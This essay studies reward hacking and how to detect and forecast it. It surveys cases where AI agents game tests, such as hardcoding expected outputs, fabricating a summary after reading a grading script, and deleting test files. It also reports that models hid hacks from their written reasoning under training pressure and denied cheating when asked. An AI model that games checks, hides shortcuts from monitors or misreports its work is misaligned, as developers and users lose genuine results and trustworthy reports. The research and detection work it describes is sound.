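# Predicting when AI agents game tests from task difficulty and agent ability

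## Gaming a test and forecasting it

An AI agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. People often check agents' programming work with automated tests, which an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written specifications for large programs, along with tests they could run while they worked. One agent wrote a 2,900-line hash table instead of a real compiler. Its code looked up each test input in the table and returned the output the test expected.

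If agents game tests mainly when they can't do the task, then someone who knew the task's difficulty and the agent's ability could estimate the probability of gaming in advance. Testing this idea requires care because researchers define gaming differently and no detection method catches every case.

### What counts as gaming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines gaming a task as taking an action that scores highly on the task's evaluation but that the model's developers or users did not intend. Many researchers call this reward hacking, though some keep that name for exploits that a model learns during training.

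One of their experiments shows both conditions. The agent must save an answer to each of a few short tasks, which are described in separate files, but one of the files is empty. The agent learns from the prompt that the grading code checks only loosely whether each task has an answer in roughly the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarize was missing, read the grading script, and made up a summary. That answer scores well, but no user would want it. An agent that saved a note about the missing file could pass the same check, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues would not count that as gaming.

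Honest failure meets neither condition, because the agent tries to solve the problem and gets it wrong. It is also much more common than gaming, at least on ordinary tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming-contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit the test files. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, OpenAI's Codex agent made an honest but wrong attempt 21.4% of the time and hardcoded test answers 0.7% of the time. Any forecast that starts from difficulty may therefore predict failure well without predicting gaming well.

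Some solutions are hard to classify as gaming or honest attempts. An agent might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call this a heuristic solution and count it separately from reward hacking, since it could be a legitimate best effort. For some agents, the gaming rate depends heavily on whether heuristic solutions are included. Anthropic's Claude Code hardcoded answers on 2.1% of the same 145 problems and gave heuristic solutions on 20.7%, so its gaming rate is about 2% without heuristic solutions and about 23% with them.

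An agent that gives up, unlike one that games the test, forgoes the score and reports that it cannot do the task, which is usually what the user would want if the task is impossible. Telling an agent that it may stop can also reduce gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added a line to the missing-file prompt telling the agent to skip any task it could not solve, gaming fell below 3% of runs for every model except Grok, which dropped to 7%.

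The hardest cases come from faulty specifications. One of the contest problems asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For an input of 1, infinitely many pairs would be valid without the problem's cap on their size, but the checker accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass without copying the expected answer, and it is not obvious that anyone would object to its copying a correct answer. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine problems that Gabor and colleagues classed as ambiguous. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their own tasks may contain ambiguities they did not catch. However, they point out that most of the tasks have a low gaming rate for at least one model, which suggests that the intended behavior was clear enough to find.

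### How researchers detect it

One way to detect gaming is to let the agent run visible tests while it works, then grade its code on held-out tests it never saw. Code that only stores the visible answers should fail the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. For a database program, the visible tests cover each type of query operation separately, and the held-out tests combine several in one query. An agent that passes every visible test and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 0.4.

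Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming because the specification already requires everything the held-out tests check. This seems too strong, since an agent that builds each feature in good faith but fails to make the features work together will also show a gap. Such mistakes probably become more common as tasks get harder, so difficulty could appear to predict gaming when it only predicts bugs. Held-out tests can also miss gaming, because a shortcut that happens to work on the hidden cases will pass them. In *EvilGenie*, Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed the held-out tests three times.

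Another method is to have a second language model read the agent's code and judge it. Gabor and colleagues found such judges more useful than held-out tests on their contest problems, though they expect judging to be harder in large codebases. In two cases, the judge missed special logic that an agent had added to satisfy an incorrect test, because it was given the problem statement and the code but not the tests.

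Mechanical checks can narrow down what the judge has to decide. *TestJack* (2026), a guide to auditing coding benchmarks, describes extracting every literal number and string from the agent's changes, finding those that also occur in the tests, and examining each match by hand. A shared 0 or standard error message is usually harmless, but a shared checksum or exact expected output usually is not. The guide also describes searching for code that checks whether a test is running, and for code that turns every error into the one type the tests require.

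File-edit checks, which flag any change to the test files, are simpler still. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates tampering with the tests from overfitting to the visible ones, where the agent leaves the test files alone and shapes its program around the examples in them. File-edit checks catch only tampering. They also raise false alarms. In *EvilGenie*, Google's Gemini sometimes deleted the test files after its correct solution had passed, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up.

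Researchers who use edit checks have to decide whether an agent that edits a test file has gamed the task even if its answer is correct. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts this as gaming. The paper does not count merely reading the test files, because the rules given to the agent allow it.

The remaining method is to plant shortcuts in the test environment in advance. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had agents play text games such as Wordle with access to a simulated file system. They hid a file containing the solution, and in some games they also left a bug in the source code. The software logs every action and flags a run as soon as the agent opens the solution file or exploits the bug. No one has to interpret the runs, which is a large advantage when comparing thousands of them. However, the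 method detects only the planted shortcuts. It may also count an agent that opened the file while looking around but didn't use it, and it doesn't work on runs already recorded in ordinary environments.

The reasoning that a model writes out as it works is another source of evidence, since agents often state openly that they are about to take a shortcut. *TestJack* accepts such remarks only as supporting evidence, and figures from Google support that caution. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During a small training run that was not part of any production model, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned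 in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, mentions stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop.

A rough calculation shows how misleading labels from such a run could be. Suppose the number of gamed solutions rose in line with those features, from 100 to 126. Someone who relied on the agents' reasoning alone would find about 89 of them at the start and about 80 at the end, and would report a fall of about 10% when gaming had risen by 26%. This is only an illustration, because the 26% refers to features of solutions and not to confirmed hacks. A forecast trained on labels like these would partly predict which agents mention gaming in their reasoning.

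Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated does not solve the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

Even with perfect labels, a gaming rate is hard to interpret without knowing which runs are in the denominator. The institute counted attempts to cheat among all runs. For GPT-5.4, that was 67 of 475, or 14.1%, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the same tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average and passed without cheating 26.1% of the time, so the same cheating amounts to about 15% of all runs. Rates can also differ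 when the denominator is the same. An earlier audit that also counted successful runs found a share of 3.4%, and the difference probably reflects some mixture of newer models, different access to tools and more thorough auditing.

### What a forecast has to do

A forecast of gaming is a probability, stated before the run, that a particular agent will game a particular task. Forecasting is harder than detection because a detector can examine what the agent did, while a forecaster has only the task, its tests, and what is known about the agent from elsewhere.

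Knowing which agent is taking a test helps a great deal in predicting whether it will game the test. Agents differ in propensity, meaning how inclined they are to game when they can. The security company Gray Swan ran leading models through the same 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A predictor based on difficulty therefore has to improve on predictions made from the agent's identity alone, and ideally it should identify the tasks on which that agent will game. Tasks also differ in opportunity, meaning whether there is a shortcut that the evaluation would reward and that the agent could find.

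A forecast can be good in two separate ways. It can rank runs well, giving higher probabilities to the runs where gaming occurs. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random gamed run has a higher forecast than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A forecast can also be well calibrated, so that, for example, the agent games the test in about 30% of the runs with a forecast of 30%.

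In a hypothetical set of ten runs, three are gamed. A first forecaster gives the runs probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on down to 0.50, and the gamed runs are the first, second and fourth on that list. A gamed run can be paired with an honest one in 21 ways, and the gamed run has the higher forecast in all but one of them, the pair made up of the honest third run and the gamed fourth. The AUC is therefore 20/21, or about 0.95, which is an excellent ranking. But the calibration is terrible, because the ten probabilities add up to 7.25, which means the forecaster expected more than seven gamed runs when there were three.

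A second forecaster assigns every run a probability of 0.3. This forecast is perfectly calibrated on these ten runs but does not distinguish between them. Its AUC is 0.5 because ties count as half.

The first forecaster's problem is easier to fix. Subtracting 0.45 from each probability leaves the order and the AUC unchanged and lowers the expected number of gamed runs to 2.75. In practice, a forecaster would have to estimate that correction from earlier runs, and would need many of them when gaming is rare. If 1% of runs were gamed, a hundred runs would contain about one case.

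Three candidate predictors come up repeatedly in what follows:

- The difficulty gap is a task's difficulty minus the agent's ability, with both placed on one scale by an item response model, a statistical model fitted to a table of which agents passed which tasks.
- Coverage is the share of the required behavior that the tests check, and low coverage leaves more room for a program that passes without working.
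- Compute is the amount of computation that went into training the agent or into the run itself, which might buy either an honest solution or a longer search for a shortcut.

No published study appears to have used an item response model to estimate the gap between task difficulty and agent ability, then compared how well that gap and the other two measures predict gaming. The evidence for using the gap is therefore indirect.

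The kind of accuracy a forecast needs depends on who is using it. Kouremetis's study involved auditing 1,518 runs individually, and few evaluators can do that for every new model. Someone with time to read only a tenth of the runs mainly needs a good ranking, to read the most suspicious ones first. A benchmark designer could use the same ranking to decide which tasks need more held-out tests before release. Someone who wants to estimate how much of a published pass rate is genuine, without auditing every pass, needs calibrated probabilities, because any error in their average carries over to the corrected pass rate.

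## Estimating agent ability and task difficulty with item response models

An agent's pass rate depends partly on which tasks it attempted, and a task's pass rate depends partly on which agents attempted it. Psychometricians, who study how to measure traits such as knowledge and ability, developed item response models to deal with the same problem in exams. These models jointly estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the test takers are agents and the questions are benchmark tasks.

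### From a table of passes to a shared scale

In a made-up example, three agents attempt two tasks ten times each, except that nobody has run agent C on task 1.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 70% |
| B | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 30% |
| C | not run | 3 of 10 | 30% |

B and C have the same overall pass rate, 30%, but they are probably not equally able. All of C's passes were on task 2, the harder task, which B passed only once.

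The simplest item response model, the Rasch model, gives each agent one number for ability, θ, and each task one number for difficulty, β. It predicts

P(pass) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. An agent with θ = 1 has a 0.73 chance of passing a task with β = 0, because σ(1) = 0.73. It has a 0.18 chance of passing a task with β = 2.5, because σ(−1.5) = 0.18. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. The difficulty gap, β − θ, is −1 for the first task and 1.5 for the second.

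We can estimate ability and difficulty by working backwards from the pass rates. Under the Rasch model, θ − β equals the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. A passed task 1 nine times and failed once, so its ability is ln 9, or about 2.2, above that task's difficulty. A passed task 2 half the time, so A's ability equals task 2's difficulty. Likewise, B's ability equals task 1's difficulty. If we set zero midway between the two tasks, A and task 2 are both at 1.1, and B and task 1 are both at −1.1. B is then 2.2 below task 2, so the model predicts that B has a 10% chance of passing it, which matches the table.

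C passed task 2 three times in ten, so its estimated ability is about 0.25, which is 0.85 below the task's difficulty. This is well above B's ability, even though B and C have the same pass rate. The model also predicts that C would pass task 1, for which it has no result, about 79% of the time.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) follows a common convention and sets the average ability to zero. A difficulty can be subtracted from an ability only if both come from the same fit, or from fits that share enough agents or tasks to line up their scales.

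### Tasks that separate agents sharply or weakly

The Rasch model assumes that the chance of passing falls off with difficulty at the same rate on every task. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each task a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − β)).

The agent with θ = 1 has a 5% chance of passing a task with β = 2.5 and a discrimination of 2. If the discrimination is 0.5, the same agent passes 32% of the time. If it is zero, every agent passes half the time, so the task provides no information about ability. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses this model for tasks from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. It argues that such tasks resemble exam questions, which differ both in difficulty and in how well they separate strong from weak test takers.

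The extra parameter makes it harder to forecast from the gap alone. A gap of 1.5 always gives an 18% chance of passing in the Rasch model, but in the two-parameter model it could give almost any chance below 50%, depending on the task. The unit of the scale also becomes arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination leaves every prediction unchanged.

Some researchers add two more parameters, a floor and a ceiling. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, use a four-parameter model in which the probability runs from c for very weak agents to d for very strong ones:

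P(pass) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − β)).

They read the floor as success by chance and the ceiling as a limit on feasibility. (A shortcut that weak agents can use might also produce a floor, which is one of several ways that gamed passes can distort a fit.)

### Fitting the model, and what the table cannot settle

Real tables have hundreds of agents, thousands of tasks and many empty cells, so no one can solve them by hand. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. It calculates this probability by multiplying together the predicted chance of each run's actual outcome, whether a pass or a fail.

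Krsteski and Meyer point out that the simplest version of this search is unreliable when some agents have few runs. The search depends only on θ − β, so if it overestimates an agent's ability, it can compensate by raising the estimated difficulty of the tasks that agent failed, which spreads the error. Most researchers therefore start from a prior, an assumption that extreme abilities and difficulties are unlikely, and estimate a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. Some use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values, and others use variational inference, a faster approximation.

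Difficulty and ability estimates seem to change little when many results are missing. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to a table that covered several agent benchmarks and was 51% full. They then deleted half of those results at random and refitted the model. The new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones, and the new abilities had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The original and new estimates could still share the same bias, since they come from the same agents and tests.

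Difficulty is even harder to estimate for tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails. Suppose agents A, B and C each fail a third task ten times. With the abilities above, the probability of all thirty failures is 73% if the task's difficulty is 5, 96% if it is 7, and 99.8% if it is 10. A higher difficulty always fits the data better, so there is no finite best estimate. Adding a prior makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then reflects the prior more than the task. Similarly, if every agent always passes a task, a lower difficulty always fits better. Liu and colleagues dropped from Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity challenges, the tasks that no model solved, because the difficulty estimates for those tasks would have been unreliable.

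Testing a wider range of agents improves difficulty estimates for easy tasks. For benchmarks that don't require an agent, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, chose 12 language models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. The weak models fail some of the easy questions, which makes it possible to estimate how easy those questions are. A wider range doesn't help with tasks that even the strongest available agent fails. This makes gaming harder to forecast, because if gaming rises with the gap between task difficulty and agent ability, it should be most common on these unsolved tasks, and for them we know only that the gap is large.

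The models also assume that one number can describe an agent's ability on all the tasks, and that once we know this ability and the tasks' difficulties, the agent's result on one task does not help predict its result on another. Agents may not satisfy either assumption. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends item response models for AI benchmarks but questions both assumptions, because checking a proof may require a different ability from writing one and some benchmarks contain tasks that are not independent. Tasks drawn from the same code repository, for example, would not be independent, since an agent that misunderstands the repository will tend to fail all of them.

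### Agents and tasks with a record

The most direct example of estimated gaps for current agents comes from security work. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) inserted vulnerabilities into real open-source repositories and asked agents to find and repair them without saying what was wrong. Eleven agents each made four attempts at each of 250 tasks, for a total of 44 attempts per task and 11,000 overall. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model to the results.

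The agents are grouped into three tiers. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top tier, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lowest. These chances correspond to difficulty gaps of about −1.2, −0.4 and 0.3 on the model's scale, so the task is slightly too hard for the lowest tier but within the ability of the other two.

The model places 66 of the 250 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, so even that agent should pass each of them less than half the time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in this count by bootstrapping, which meant refitting the model to 300 resampled versions of the data. The 95% range was 48 to 78 tasks, or about a fifth to just under a third of the benchmark. Even with 44 attempts per task, we can't be sure whether the gap between difficulty and ability is positive or negative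 for many tasks whose difficulty is close to the agent's ability.

Twenty of the tasks had no passes from any agent. Because every agent attempted every task equally often, the Rasch model gives the same difficulty estimate to all tasks with the same number of passes. These 20 tasks therefore share one estimate, and the model cannot rank them by difficulty.

A single ability score per agent also seems too simple here. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. With only four attempts per task, luck would produce some of this. But the leading agent also changes from one class of vulnerability to another, which looks more like a real difference in strengths. Attempts blocked by a provider's safety filter also count as failures, so the filter can lower an agent's estimated ability.

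Krsteski and Meyer fitted a Rasch model to outcomes from 17 agent benchmarks, with 5,230 tasks and 497 agents in their main analysis. Ranking individual runs by θ − β separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.937. They computed the AUC on the same results they had used to fit the model, so it measures how well the model describes those results more than how well it would predict new ones.

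A fairer test hides some results before fitting. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, worked with public results from four programming benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real issues in Python repositories, and people have checked its tasks.
- SWE-bench Pro has a similar format, with harder tasks and more varied repositories.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks in a computer terminal.
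- GSO asks agents to speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed that an expert's version reached, without breaking it.

Ge and colleagues hid a random part of the SWE-bench Verified results and predicted it from the rest, with an AUC of 0.939. Every agent and task in the hidden part also appeared in the remaining results, in other combinations. Under those conditions, the scale seems to predict passes (which include any gamed ones) very well.

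Krsteski and Meyer argue that AUC overstates how well these models predict, a concern for any forecast that pools many agents. The AUC here is the chance that θ − β is higher for a successful run than for a failed one. If a forecaster gives every task the same difficulty, β cancels out, and the AUC becomes the chance that the successful run came from the more able agent. In their data, this forecaster scores 0.715 without using any information about the tasks. One that gives each task the average difficulty of its benchmark scores 0.806, though it cannot distinguish between two tasks in the same benchmark.

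AUC can still be useful, but because of this criticism it needs a baseline for comparison, as would a pooled AUC for gaming. For a single agent, θ is constant, so only the difficulty estimates can help with prediction.

Benchmarks are also limited by how unevenly their tasks are spread across difficulty levels. Sun and colleagues put the task difficulties in 25 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for stretches with no tasks. In a 50-task version of SWE-bench, the five widest empty stretches take up 47% of the scale. A plot of an agent's gaming rate against the gap between its ability and task difficulty on that benchmark would have no data for almost half of the range.

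### Placing a new agent

A newly built agent has no results of its own. If it combines a language model and a scaffold that have both appeared before in other agents, Ge and colleagues can estimate its ability without running it. They split ability into two parts and add them:

P(pass) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β).

Separating the language model's ability from the scaffold's also lets us put results from different benchmarks on one scale. Two leaderboards rarely list the same agent, but they often list the same language model in different scaffolds, and these shared models link the results.

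For new combinations of familiar language models and scaffolds, the AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A baseline that used only each task's average pass rate scored 0.852 and 0.839. The other two benchmarks run every language model in the same scaffold, so they could not be used for this test. There is little evidence that adding the model's and scaffold's abilities is the only right way to combine them. Taking the larger of the two gave an AUC of 0.937 on hidden SWE-bench Verified results, against 0.939 for the sum. Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may stop being separable as developers train models together with specialized scaffolds.

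This method doesn't help when the language model itself is new, as it usually is after a release. Someone has to run the agent on at least a few tasks. A run is most informative when the agent has an even chance of passing, because the result is hardest to predict. In the Rasch model, the information from a run is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of passing. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.09 when p is 0.9. Adaptive testing re-estimates the agent's ability after every run and picks the most informative task next. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) does this but measures information as a² p(1 − p), where a is the task's discrimination, so it also favors tasks with high discrimination.

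Ge and colleagues simulated adaptive testing on SWE-bench Verified with 30 held-out agents. Before any runs, they estimated each agent's ability by adding the abilities of its model and scaffold. This estimate was off by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a true 50% chance of passing into a forecast of 31% or 69%. A method that started with only a vague prior and chose tasks at random needed about ten tasks to do as well. After roughly 40 tasks, the methods gave similar results.

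Duan and colleagues' method, PTA-IRT, uses the recorded steps of past runs as well as their final results. A language model summarizes what earlier agents explored and edited on each task. PTA-IRT uses these summaries to fit the four-parameter model and to choose the tenth of the benchmark that a new agent will attempt. Across four versions of SWE-bench, the estimated overall pass rate was off by 4.1 percentage points on average, against 12.6 for the best of the older methods they compared. The estimated ranking of agents had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking.

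These are good results for estimating agent ability, but the gap also depends on task difficulty. Duan and colleagues score overall pass rates and rankings, where errors in the difficulty of individual tasks can cancel out. An agent's ability therefore looks fairly easy to estimate, as long as other agents' results have already established how difficult the tasks are.

### Placing a new task

The most reliable way to estimate a new task's difficulty is to run agents of known ability on it. Sun and colleagues hold the abilities fixed and estimate only the new difficulty, which puts the task on the existing scale without refitting the rest of the model. The best estimate is the difficulty at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number. If agent A from the example above passed a new task in seven of ten attempts and agent B passed it in two of ten, the task's difficulty would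 be about 0.27, which gives an expected total of nine passes.

Agent runs are expensive, so researchers often want to avoid them. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for an average evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, so they tried to predict a task's difficulty from its contents. They fitted an ordinary Rasch model to the tasks with results, then trained a linear regression to predict each task's fitted difficulty from a list of features. They then applied the regression to held-out tasks.

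The features came from two sources. One was an embedding of the task and its reference solution, which is a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The other was a set of 15 ratings by language models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced most of these, rating things like how much specialized knowledge the task needed, how hard a solution would be to verify, and how complex the reference solution was. A GPT-5.4 agent explored the repository and supplied the rest. The results for held-out tasks were as follows.

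| Benchmark | Baseline AUC | AUC with both kinds of feature | Oracle AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The baseline predicts an agent's average pass rate for every task, so it uses no information about the task itself. It is close to the constant-difficulty forecaster that Krsteski and Meyer warn about, and it scores about the same. The improvement over this baseline comes from the features.

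Ge and colleagues computed the oracle values by fitting a Rasch model to all of the results, including the ones they then scored, so these values are not forecasts. They show how well a Rasch model could do with perfect predictions of difficulty. The features close a little over half of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on SWE-bench Verified, and about a third on GSO and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

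Some of this accuracy depends on information that an outsider would not have. The AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.786 with ratings based only on the problem statement, and 0.845 with ratings that also used the repository, the tests and the reference solution. These two figures come from a separate comparison in which features were chosen slightly differently. A benchmark designer has all of these materials before release, so they could realistically use the fuller ratings to decide which tasks need more attention.

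Krsteski and Meyer's results are less encouraging. They predicted difficulty mainly from descriptions of the task and its environment. A language model wrote out its reasoning about each task, and they measured how uncertain other language models were about each next word of that text. They combined these measurements with an embedding, the structure of the description and information about the benchmark. To avoid the problem with AUC, they measured how well the predictions ordered the tasks within each benchmark. The rank correlation with the fitted difficulties was 0.399 for held-out tasks, where 0 would mean no relationship. In a related comparison of regression methods, a similar predictor ordered two tasks from the same benchmark correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

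The two studies differ in benchmarks, features and measures, so their results don't contradict each other. I would put more weight on the rank correlation for forecasting gaming, because it isolates the part of the gap that varies between tasks.

A third way to estimate a task's difficulty is from how long it takes a person. Liu and colleagues compared their fitted difficulties with human completion times for METR's tasks and found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a typical four-hour task would be about 1.7 units harder than a one-hour task. With a discrimination of 1, an agent that passes one-hour tasks half the time would pass the four-hour task about 15% of the time.

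*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a simple but crude reason to expect an agent's success rate to follow roughly a sigmoid curve in the logarithm of task length. The paper assumes that a long task is about as hard as its hardest step. It represents a task of length n by n random numbers and an agent by m random numbers from the same distribution, and the agent succeeds if it has the largest number. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the agent succeeds with probability m / (m + n). This equals σ(ln m − ln n), which is the Rasch model with ability ln m and difficulty ln n.

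The link between difficulty and human time is weaker within a narrower set of tasks. METR's tasks range from single computer operations to research engineering, and a wide range of lengths makes a high R² easier to reach. On Cybench, R² was 0.45, but Liu and colleagues' predictions from difficulty were between half and twice the recorded human time for 92.3% of the tasks in the analysis. Estimating difficulty from human time instead would have placed those tasks within about 0.85 units of their fitted difficulty. An error of that size could change a 50% chance of passing to 30% or 70%.

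### Placing a new benchmark

Predictions get worse when no agent has attempted any part of the benchmark. Ge and colleagues trained on three of their benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth, using only agents whose language models and scaffolds appeared in the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, the AUC was between 0.667 and 0.696, depending on the features, against a baseline of 0.571. On GSO, it was between 0.719 and 0.743, against 0.637. The oracle values were again above 0.91. Ge and colleagues describe the predicted difficulties in this setting as a coarse first estimate.

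In Krsteski and Meyer's data, the rank correlation fell from 0.399 to 0.225 when the whole benchmark was new. In a related comparison, their method ordered pairs of tasks correctly about 60% of the time, but this varied widely between benchmarks. Changing the regression method did not fix this. Random forests did slightly better than linear regression on new tasks from familiar benchmarks but clearly worse on new benchmarks, perhaps because they had learned patterns specific to their training benchmarks.

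These scores measure ranking, not calibration, so they would not reveal an error in the overall level of difficulty. If a method ranked the tasks in a new benchmark perfectly but placed them all 1.5 units too low, every gap between ability and difficulty would be off by 1.5, and tasks with a forecast pass rate of 50% would have a true pass rate of 18%. Krsteski and Meyer rescale difficulty within each benchmark before predicting it, so their main predictions omit the overall level. Those predictions can rank the tasks, but they can't be subtracted from an agent's ability until someone restores the original scale.

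The estimated gap between ability and difficulty is therefore reliable for agents and tasks with plenty of results, except for tasks that no agent has solved. Estimating it for a new agent takes perhaps a few dozen runs on familiar tasks. For new tasks in a familiar benchmark, predictions from the task's contents are good enough to help decide which runs to read first, but too rough to trust for any single task. For a new benchmark, it would be unwise to rely on predicted gaps before running several known agents on a sample of its tasks. Those runs would fix the level of the scale, which is the hardest part to predict from task descriptions.

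## How gamed passes and broken tasks distort difficulty estimates

An item response model treats the recorded passes and failures as correct. When an agent games a task and the tests accept the result, most benchmarks record an ordinary pass. The fitted model then underestimates the task's difficulty and overestimates the agent's ability. This is a problem for forecasting gaming from the gap between task difficulty and agent ability, because the gaming itself changes the estimated gap.

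### How gaming shrinks the estimated gap

In the Rasch model, an agent with ability θ = 0 honestly passes a task with difficulty β = 2 in 12% of runs. If it games the tests in 30% of the runs it would otherwise have failed, that adds about 26 percentage points, and the recorded pass rate is 38%. With the agent's ability held at 0, a 38% pass rate implies a difficulty of about 0.48, roughly a quarter of the true value.

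If the agent gamed the tests on 30% of the attempts it would otherwise fail, and did so at the same rate on every task, the estimated difficulties would keep the tasks in the right order but bunch the hard ones together. The recorded pass rate would be 0.3 + 0.7σ(θ − β), which never falls below 30%, so no task could have an estimated difficulty above 0.85. This is an item response model with a floor of 0.3, so fitting a model with a floor could recover the true difficulties.

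If the gap between task difficulty and agent ability drives gaming, an agent should game a larger share of its would-be failures as the gap grows. In the invented example below, the same agent attempts three tasks, and that share rises from 10% to 60%.

| True difficulty | Honest pass rate | Share of would-be failures gamed | Gaming rate among all runs | Recorded pass rate | Estimated difficulty |
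|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 10% | 7% | 34% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 12% | 30% | 26% | 38% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 57% | 62% | −0.49 |

The estimated difficulties are in the reverse of the true order. The agent games the hardest task most, but that task now looks easiest, so a plot of gaming against estimated difficulty would make it look as if agents game easy tasks.

A much smaller rise in gaming would also reverse the order of the two hardest tasks. The agent's honest failure rate is 88% at a difficulty of 2 and 95% at a difficulty of 3, so the extra difficulty changes the recorded pass rate very little. If the agent games 30% of its would-be failures on the middle task and more than about 35% on the hardest, the hardest task will have the higher recorded pass rate. For tasks well beyond an agent's ability, differences in recorded pass rates may mostly reflect differences in gaming.

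Converting repeated attempts into a single pass or fail can make this worse. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Ge and colleagues counted a task as passed if the agent passed at least half of its attempts. With enough attempts, the agent in the table would fail the first two tasks under this rule and pass only the hardest.

Gamed passes distort ability estimates too. If honest agents' results had already fixed the middle task's difficulty at 2, the gaming agent's 38% pass rate would imply an ability of about 1.5 instead of 0. The agents that game most would therefore seem to have the smallest gaps between task difficulty and ability. Gamed passes also lower the estimated difficulty of tasks that honest agents passed, so the same results give those agents lower ability estimates.

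### How large the problem is

The distortion depends on how many tasks agents can game and on how often they do so in ordinary runs. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied how many tasks can be gamed, using 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. An added prompt told the agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 trials produced 395 candidate tasks. Further trials, automated classification and manual spot checks confirmed that 331 tasks, or 18% of the original set, could be gamed.

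*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports higher numbers than *Terminal Wrench*. An audit of 1,860 tasks from the same benchmarks, with the same three language models, found 409 exploitable tasks, or 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it found a confirmed exploit for 47 of the 89 tasks, whereas *Terminal Wrench* includes only 14 of them. Both papers report 3,632 gamed runs, so they probably used the same runs and different criteria for including a task, but neither explains the difference. A language model decided which passes were gamed, and people who checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit found no false positives.

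Terminal-Bench 2.0 is one of the four benchmarks that Ge and colleagues used to estimate difficulty, so even the lower count is a reason for caution. However, both counts measure the opportunity to game tests, because the agents were told to look for exploits, while agents in ordinary leaderboard runs are not.

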